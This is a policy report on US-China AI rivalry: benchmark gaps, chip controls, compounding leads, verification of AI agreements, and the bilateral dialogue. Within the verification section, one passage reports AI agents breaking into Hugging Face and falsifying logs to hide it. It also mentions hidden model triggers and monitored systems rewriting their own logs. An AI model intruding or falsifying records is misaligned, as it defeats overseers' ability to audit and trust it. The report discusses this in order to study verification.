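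The United States also restricts investment in Chinese AI companies. Since January 2025, American investors have had to report some deals and have been barred from others. The ban covers companies whose models are meant for military use or mass surveillance, and those that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of a frontier model in 2023. According to Peng, the US government imposed its first fine under the rules in October 2026, over a Chinese robotics deal. An American fund that wants to invest in Moonshot may now face both a US ban and a requirement to get Beijing's permission.

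The Manus order has American precedents. A Chinese company took full control of the dating app Grindr in January 2018, and American officials later made it sell the app because they worried about users' data. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app.

The United States buys military AI openly. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even at full value, OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts would be less than half of 1 per cent of what the two companies now earn in a year, so they can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. DeepSeek is much less likely to be able to risk offending the Chinese state, which also controls the company's access to a stock exchange and influences who gets domestic chips.

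These comparisons weaken any claim that state shareholding or investment screening is unique to China. Two differences remain, and they matter more than the size of a stake.

One difference is how a government treats the people who run a company. American officials made Grindr's owner sell it, but they did not stop its executives from leaving the United States while the case was open. Chinese officials barred two Manus founders from travelling before ruling on the deal. A founder who expects this treatment has to consider what officials want in every large decision, even when they have given no order.

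Another difference is whether a company can challenge the government. ByteDance took the TikTok law to the Supreme Court and lost in January 2025, but it was able to argue its case in public against a published law. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, beyond what the law seemed to allow. American companies can't always count on the government to follow its own rules, but they can usually find out what the rules are and challenge them.

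In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order.

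The American government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to remove limits on military use of its AI, which is close to what critics fear from Beijing. But Anthropic kept its limits, criticised the Pentagon publicly and went on raising billions of dollars. By contrast, after Jack Ma criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech in October 2020, they stopped Ant's share sale within two weeks, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. Liang has more control over his company's votes than the head of any leading American lab, but those votes would not enable him to refuse if officials demanded an unpublished model.

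## Whether a lead in AI would last

American companies still make the most capable AI models. On most broad tests the best Chinese models are about four to nine months behind, and China is further behind in computing power than in models. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a determined rival can tolerate that gap and perhaps close it. But if AI starts to improve much faster, being the same few months behind could leave a rival too far back to catch up.

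### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The gap between open and closed models is a fair stand-in for the gap between Chinese and American ones. Some open models are American and some Chinese ones are closed, but the best open model that spring was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which also beat Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

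A small error in a model's score can greatly change the estimate of how many months it lags behind. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi was therefore five to eight months behind, and a change of about two points in its score could move it to either end of that range. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi is much wider, from about 148 to 159.

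CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind leading American models. It estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved, then counted the months between the release of V4 Pro and that of GPT-5, an earlier American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, but DeepSeek chose the tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen.

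The choice matters because the gap between V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varies so much from test to test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
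| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both get nearly everything right in mathematics, so the test no longer shows which is better. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, which means its odds of solving a given task are roughly 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

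Other reports make the gap look tiny. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put it at 2.7 per cent in March, and the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. The best models are rated about 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without any model getting better or worse.

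Good tests can give very different results for the same model, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it trailed the best American models at hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models gained the ability to run any code on the target in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

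Cyber skill is probably the best of these measures of power over other states, since a government could use it immediately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But the models GLM-5.2 had caught up with came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with a newer Zhipu model as the leading open-weight model.

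CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the lag at about four months for cyber, but at six months overall. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half, because the lag is longer on tests that developers cannot see. Some of that extra lag may not be real, since testers often use outside hosting companies that don't always run open models well.

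It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's chart shows it widening, while an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. The article suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. The latest figures favour the United States. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives late-November index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and writes that China's lag could reach nine months.

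### Chips, and computers rented abroad

The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. It estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as many for GPT-5 and Elon Musk's xAI about 86 times as many for Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025, though it labels the two American figures speculative. The best current comparison of the two countries is the Rhodium Group's estimate that China's spending on its AI build-out is 15 to 20 per cent of America's. Chinese buyers pay far more for the best chips, so the gap in computing power could be wider.

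Kimi K2.5, released about half a year after Grok 4, nevertheless scored slightly higher. Matching a level that someone else has reached evidently takes far fewer resources than reaching it first. By then the methods are better known, and the follower can learn from the leader's published work and from its model's answers. Compute matters more to a country that wants to overtake, since it would then have no leader to learn from.

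China is short of compute mainly because it can neither buy the best chips freely nor make them in large numbers. The Netherlands has never let ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, sell them to China. Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but in August 2025 the company had to delay a new model after failing to train it on those chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

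Chinese companies got round the American chip bans by renting chips in data centres abroad, which the rules still allowed. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia by November 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Ukrainian site Delo.ua. DeepSeek trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans.

The United States restricted Chinese companies' renting of computing power in November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to sell advanced chips if it knows that a data centre, or a linked group of them, will use them to give Chinese-controlled companies more than a set amount of computing power. A supplier counts as knowing if it is aware that this is very likely. The rule also covers anyone who trains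 a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced" chips. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as fast as the H100 and H200.

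At 400 trillion useful calculations a second each, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 750 H100 chips would take about seven and a half months to train Kimi K2.5 and seven years to train GPT-5. A Chinese lab can still rent enough chips for experiments, but it would need a licence from American officials to rent enough to train a frontier model.

Some companies will suffer more than others. Moonshot prefers to rent computing power abroad, and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign supply, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas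 computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 will be the critical year for finding out whether such systems can sustain a long training run at close to Western performance.

These forecasts come from unnamed insiders and one consultant, and the rule may prove weaker in practice. American officials review licences case by case, and the government has eased chip controls before and enforces them unevenly. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

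### Why the pace of progress decides the argument

Suppose two countries' AI improves equally fast and one is always six months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is one and a half doublings ahead, a factor of about 2.8. If it doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, a factor of 64. The factor is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

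| Time to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | With a nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 512 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that capability is a single quantity that can double, that growth has no ceiling, and that both countries speed up together while the lag in months stays the same.

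The example's four-month doubling time is close to real estimates. METR, an American group that tests AI, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR found that this length had been doubling about every three months since 2024, and Anthropic later put the doubling time at roughly four months. If task length doubles every four months and the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, a rival six months behind can do tasks of nearly six hours, which is useful for much of the same work. If it doubles every month, the rival's limit is 15 minutes.

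A 64-fold difference in task length doesn't necessarily mean a 64-fold difference in power. If a government already has a model good enough to break into a power grid, a better one might add little. But a small advantage in finding software flaws could matter a great deal if it decides who gets into a network first.

The weakest assumption is that both sides advance at the same speed. If the leader switches to doubling every month while the rival still doubles every four months, a 2.8-fold lead grows to 64-fold within half a year. If the rival then speeds up to match, the lead stays at 64-fold for as long as the monthly pace lasts. The leader would have its best chance to do something irreversible during that fast period, which might be short.

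### Whether progress is feeding on itself

Monthly doubling would probably require AI to do most of the work of improving AI. Even then, progress might not speed up, because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next takes three-quarters as long, and the doubling time falls from four months to about one within a year or so. But if each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the doublings take 4 months, then 5, then more than 6, and progress slows even though AI is helping.

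Nobody has measured both of these numbers well. The laboratories have measured how much of the work their models do, which is easier to measure. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026, and that in August Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers also say their models are speeding up their research.

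These figures show that the laboratories' way of working is changing fast, but they are weaker evidence that research has sped up as much. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's system completed still needed human help. Writing code is also only part of research. If programming takes half of a team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works only twice as fast, because people still have to choose the questions and wait for experiments to finish on scarce chips.

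There are few outside tests of AI's research ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two questions are a tiny sample, and newer models have since overtaken the ones the agents used.

If the feedback were already strong, the best models should be improving at an increasing rate. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The trend since 2024 had been 14 to 15. Progress has been fast and may have sped up slightly, but it is far from explosive. The index could miss an early acceleration, because faster research improves released models only months later.

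In a paper that the Brazilian magazine Exame covered in September, more than 20 researchers cite tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that happens, American labs would gain more than Chinese ones, because they have more chips to run automated researchers on.

### What wears a lead away

Copying has probably done the most to keep China close. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, and the committees want Congress to act against them, so both have reasons to make these claims. Moonshot says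 Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design.

The best evidence that copying matters is Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.5. The company missed its November date partly because of better defences against distillation, according to The Business Times. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Chinese labs now face both these defences and limits on rented computers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the defences mainly slow the refining of existing models, while the limits will hurt the long training runs behind new flagships.

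Published weights would make a Chinese lead easier to erode than an American one, because a rival would only have to match what the developer had held back. Staff who change jobs also take knowledge with them, though China's exit controls and America's visa rules now make moving between the two countries harder.

Slow adoption gives a rival time to catch up. An army that gets a better model still has to test it, connect it to its equipment and train people to use it. If that takes two years, a six-month lead in models may disappear before it has any military effect. Cyberattack is the exception, because AISI's four to seven months is about how long defenders have to repair their systems before an open model gives everyone the same skills.

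Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead could achieve. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s at the end of 2024, and the United States has several thousand warheads. To gain the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, the leader would have to neutralise nearly all of the other side's weapons at once, with no chance to practise.

### What could preserve one

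Chips are the most durable part of the American lead. A rival can copy a model in months, but it takes years to build a chip factory and learn to run it well, and the leader keeps adding chips in the meantime. Export controls lengthen the American lead now, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which could shorten the lead in the 2030s. An American researcher quoted by Semafor thought it was only "a matter of time" before Chinese chipmakers caught up.

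Keeping a model secret also helps a lab stay ahead, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. This works only if the lab also guards the weights, since a thief who copied them would immediately catch up.

The effects of a lead could also outlast it. A government that was ahead in cyberattack for six months might gain hidden access to a rival's power grid and telephone networks, and keep it for years after the rival had an equally good model. It might also delay its rival by sabotaging a chip factory or a training run. Either would do more to make an advantage permanent than a few more points on an index, but could also start a war.

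If leads in AI do lock in, the United States currently looks more likely to benefit. It has better models, far more compute and more money to buy more, and its companies publish less of their best work. China would have to overtake it first, which the gap in compute makes unlikely in the next year or two. The outcome of a lock-in in the mid-2030s is much harder to predict, because by then China could have its own advanced chips as well as cheap electricity and a large supply of engineers.

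## Whether outsiders could verify what China has built

Every estimate of how far China trails in AI leaves out the models that Chinese labs have not released. How much outsiders can learn varies across money, people, compute, models and how those models are used.

### What outsiders can already find out

Money is easiest to follow when a company sells shares to the public. Before Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it had to disclose spending about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders had to work out its value from the filings of companies that had invested in it. DeepSeek's planned share sale in Shanghai would require it to reveal far more. Analysts can trace much of the state's investment through company registers, though the totals for government funds conflict. Local discounts on land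 and electricity are harder to find, and outsiders cannot see secret military research.

DeepSeek's technical papers list the staff who worked on its models and mark those who have left. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution used these lists to trace the careers of about 200 researchers, and found that more than half had trained and worked only in China. But author lists don't show what each person is working on now, and a lab can stop publishing them at any time. People on classified projects would never appear on them.

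The industry ministry publishes a national total for computing power but doesn't say who has the advanced chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to show that developers planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts. American officials believed there were only about 25,000 such chips in the country. Outsiders could establish that the sites existed and what their owners hoped to buy, but not which chips had been installed.

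Developers decide whether to make their models public. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but keeps Qwen 3.6 Max on its own servers, where outsiders can send it prompts but can't examine the model itself. If Alibaba has a better model that it uses only internally, foreigners will probably learn of it only from a leak.

The uses of AI are the hardest to see. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered hackers using Claude to target about 30 companies and government agencies, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could see the attack because the hackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no supplier would have been watching. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) similarly notes that checks on public AI products would miss private systems for cyberattacks or disinformation. Published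 army contracts reveal only some of the military uses.

### What a power supply reveals

A large data centre is difficult to hide because it needs so much electricity. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An Nvidia H100, the most common chip there, uses about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest powers the other server parts, the network and the cooling.

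Multiplying the number of chips by 1.5 kilowatts gives the power needs of other sites. The training times below are based on Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, with each chip assumed to do 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| H100-class chips | Power needed | Time to train Kimi K2.5 | Time to train GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1.1 megawatts | 7.5 months | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 17 days | 6 months |
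| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 40 hours | 18 days |
| 200,000 | 300 megawatts | 20 hours | 9 days |

An analyst usually has to estimate the number of chips at a site from its power lines or cooling units, and the estimate depends on whose chips they are. SemiAnalysis has published power and speed figures for large systems built from Huawei's chips and from Nvidia chips newer than the H100. If cooling and losses add a fifth to the power these systems use, a 150-megawatt site full of the Huawei systems would do the work of about 70,000 H100s, and one full of the Nvidia systems would do the work of more than 150,000. The site might also be half empty, as many Chinese data centres are.

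Even a perfect count of the computers would not identify the model, because they could be training one very large system, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions. The power supply does limit how large a model a site can train in a given time. A 15-megawatt site, for example, cannot train something the size of GPT-5 in a month. But compute is a rough guide to quality. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4, which probably took far more compute to train.

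### What published weights reveal

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test it as often as they like without revealing their questions to the developer. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see how much it would help someone build a weapon or attack a network. With a closed model, the developer can watch the questions, change the answers or cut off the tester.

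Weights can also help outsiders check a developer's claims. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, which many people found too low to believe. Anyone who downloads V3 can confirm that it uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in the 2.66 million chip-hours reported for the main training stage, each chip would have to do about 340 trillion calculations a second, which the chips DeepSeek named can do.

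DeepSeek's claim was therefore plausible, but the calculation doesn't prove it. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how many tokens it was trained on or how many chips its developer used. DeepSeek also disclosed that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments, but many news reports presented it as a total cost of under $6 million.

Testers can also miss problems such as a hidden loyalty that only a particular trigger brings out. Outsiders have trouble proving whether a developer trained its model on an American competitor's answers.

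China's best published model shows only the minimum of what its labs have built. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so for about seven months its public products understated what it had built. That delay is nearly as long as China's estimated lag behind the United States. American labs also hold models back, so comparing published models misjudges the gap only if one country waits much longer than the other, and outsiders cannot tell whether one does.

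### How governments could check each other

The field began with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard. Chinchilla is a language model. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's data, and it changes if the data change. The chips' owner would keep a full account of every large training run, and inspectors would read the records from a random sample of chips. They would then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the account produced the same fingerprints.

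The sample could be fairly small. If a forbidden training run used 5 per cent of a site's chips, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. But they could not sample chips they didn't know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to track who bought chips.

Researchers have since added many other methods. Baker and his colleagues describe more than 20 mechanisms and arrange them in six layers. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people. The layers would be largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and others, examines which agreements states could check without exposing their commercial and military secrets.

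| Method | What it could establish | How mature it is | What both sides would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many advanced chips each buyer received | Partly in use for American export licences | Access to the sales records of Huawei as well as Nvidia |
| Satellite and power data | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | In use now | Nothing, though sharing electricity data would help |
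| On-site inspection | How many chips a declared site holds | Routine under some arms treaties, untried for AI | Foreign inspectors in the leading labs' data centres |
| Secure logging | What declared chips have been computing | Research designs that rival states have not tried | Monitoring equipment that both sides trust |
| Protected whistleblowers | That an undeclared project exists | Limited legal protection in the United States, very little in China | Staff reporting on secret state work |

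Chip records work well because so few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that this supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. But a sales record shows who bought a chip, not who has it now or who is renting it. American investigators are still looking into possible smuggling by an executive tied to the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. As China makes more of its own chips, it will also hold more of the records.

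Inspectors could compare the chips at a site with those records. China already admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspecting a data centre would be more awkward, because it may hold a company's most valuable secrets and a competitor's government would send some of the inspectors. Inspectors would also see only what was there on the day they visited.

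Logging would cover the time between visits, but each side would have to trust the equipment. An American official has little reason to believe a record made by a Huawei chip. Chinese officials have the same doubts about Nvidia, which they summoned in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record the traffic between a whole group of computers and the outside world, so that they would not have to rely on the chips. This would give them raw evidence of what the computers had been doing, but they would need other methods to judge whether any of it broke the rules.

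AI agents may also tamper with records, and a log is of little use to an inspector if the monitored system can rewrite it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

Whistleblowers are the only one of these sources that could reveal a project nobody had thought to look for. They have occasionally succeeded in China. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told foreign journalists that officials were hiding SARS cases in Beijing, and within weeks the health minister and the city's mayor had lost their posts. An AI researcher who did the same today could face prosecution for revealing state secrets, and the new exit bans would make it harder to leave the country first. For whistleblowing to count as verification, a government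 would have to protect people whose disclosures embarrassed it.

A verification method that seems sound in theory may still fail against a determined opponent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore recommends exercises in which one team tries to evade the checks and another tries to catch it. These exercises would be an easy first step, since each government could run them on its own before signing any agreement.

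### Which parts nobody could verify

People who call a Chinese lead unverifiable are partly right. Some facts are unknown because nobody has agreed to reveal them, but others would remain uncertain under any agreement governments are likely to sign.

China's AI spending, staff numbers and the chips at known sites are mostly unknown because no agreement allows outsiders to check them. Auditors and inspectors have checked similar things in other industries for decades. Verifying what the chips have computed is harder because the monitoring equipment still needs years of development and testing, but no known obstacle makes it impossible.

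Hidden data centres are the most serious technical obstacle to verification. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, outsiders can mostly find unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-class chips, but they cannot rule out a concealed site of between 10,000 and 100,000. By the estimate above, a site with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts and could train a model the size of GPT-5 in less than three weeks. An undeclared programme near the frontier is therefore technically possible.

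A hidden site with a hundred thousand good chips would still take a large share of China's supply, and the country's public labs are already short of them. Foreign analysts might notice the missing chips before they found the building. This protection against secret sites will weaken as China makes more chips and as developers learn to train good models with less compute, because smaller sites would then be worth hiding.

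No inspection could prove that a government doesn't have a copy of a model. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary disks, so a state could sign an agreement, open every data centre and still keep an undeclared copy. To use that copy at scale it would need chips, and inspectors might notice those. Research ideas are even harder to inspect. If a team in Hangzhou has found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, the discovery may exist only in a few people's heads until they use it.

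Verifying what a government has built would not establish what it will do with it, because even a government that truthfully declares everything can change its mind later.

Outsiders could get good evidence about whether China was preparing a very large training run, much weaker evidence about how good the resulting model was, and almost none about how the leadership would use it. Evidence about the training run alone might be enough for a government deciding whether it could safely slow down, as long as frontier models still had to be trained at enormous sites.

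### Secret work in American labs

Chinese officials have many of the same problems verifying what the United States has built, but they know more about American companies' finances and data centres than outsiders know about China's. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta publish audited accounts, and Anthropic has had to do the same since its share sale. American data centres generate planning applications, electricity contracts and complaints from neighbours, much of which is reported in local newspapers.

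Chinese observers know less about American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models or offer those models in China, so Chinese testers can't examine GPT-6 Astra the way CAISI examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro. They also can't see what Claude does in classified American networks. Neither country can inspect the other's unreleased models.

American companies have agreed to some checks, but Chinese officials would gain little from them. At a meeting with the White House on 3 December 2026, six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company would choose its own auditor, and the announcement does not give foreign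 governments access to the results.

Staff in the United States can speak more freely than staff in China. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and American journalists can publish what they hear. People doing classified work have less of this freedom, because they may go to prison for talking to a reporter.

The two governments also differ in how much they need verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States might not need international cooperation if export controls and very strong security around its models preserved its lead. China can't rely on that because it is behind. But the United States would still have to know that it was ahead, and it has no reliable way to find out how capable China's unreleased models are.

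### The US-China AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI risks, but not yet about inspecting each other. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

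Trump and Xi made the arrangement official at their Washington summit that week, setting up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026". The two governments also used different names for the subject, since the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

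An incident channel could be useful even without verification. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could call Beijing before anyone retaliated. But Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out it is unclear how either side would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Sharing evidence from trustworthy logs would help, even if the two countries never agreed to limit AI.

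The channel would also need domestic rules in both countries. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, goes further and calls for deadlines, a list of what the two sides must share, and consequences for a government that fails to report.

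Bessent raised expectations on 10 November by saying in a speech that the US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this appeared in no written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because an observer could confirm that an officer had pressed a button but not that the officer had thought about the decision.

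It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri still described it in Caixin as set for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the exchange.

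Abiri wants the next round to cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a modest step towards verification, because governments that agreed on the same tests could compare results. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Neither side has publicly proposed letting the other inspect a data centre.
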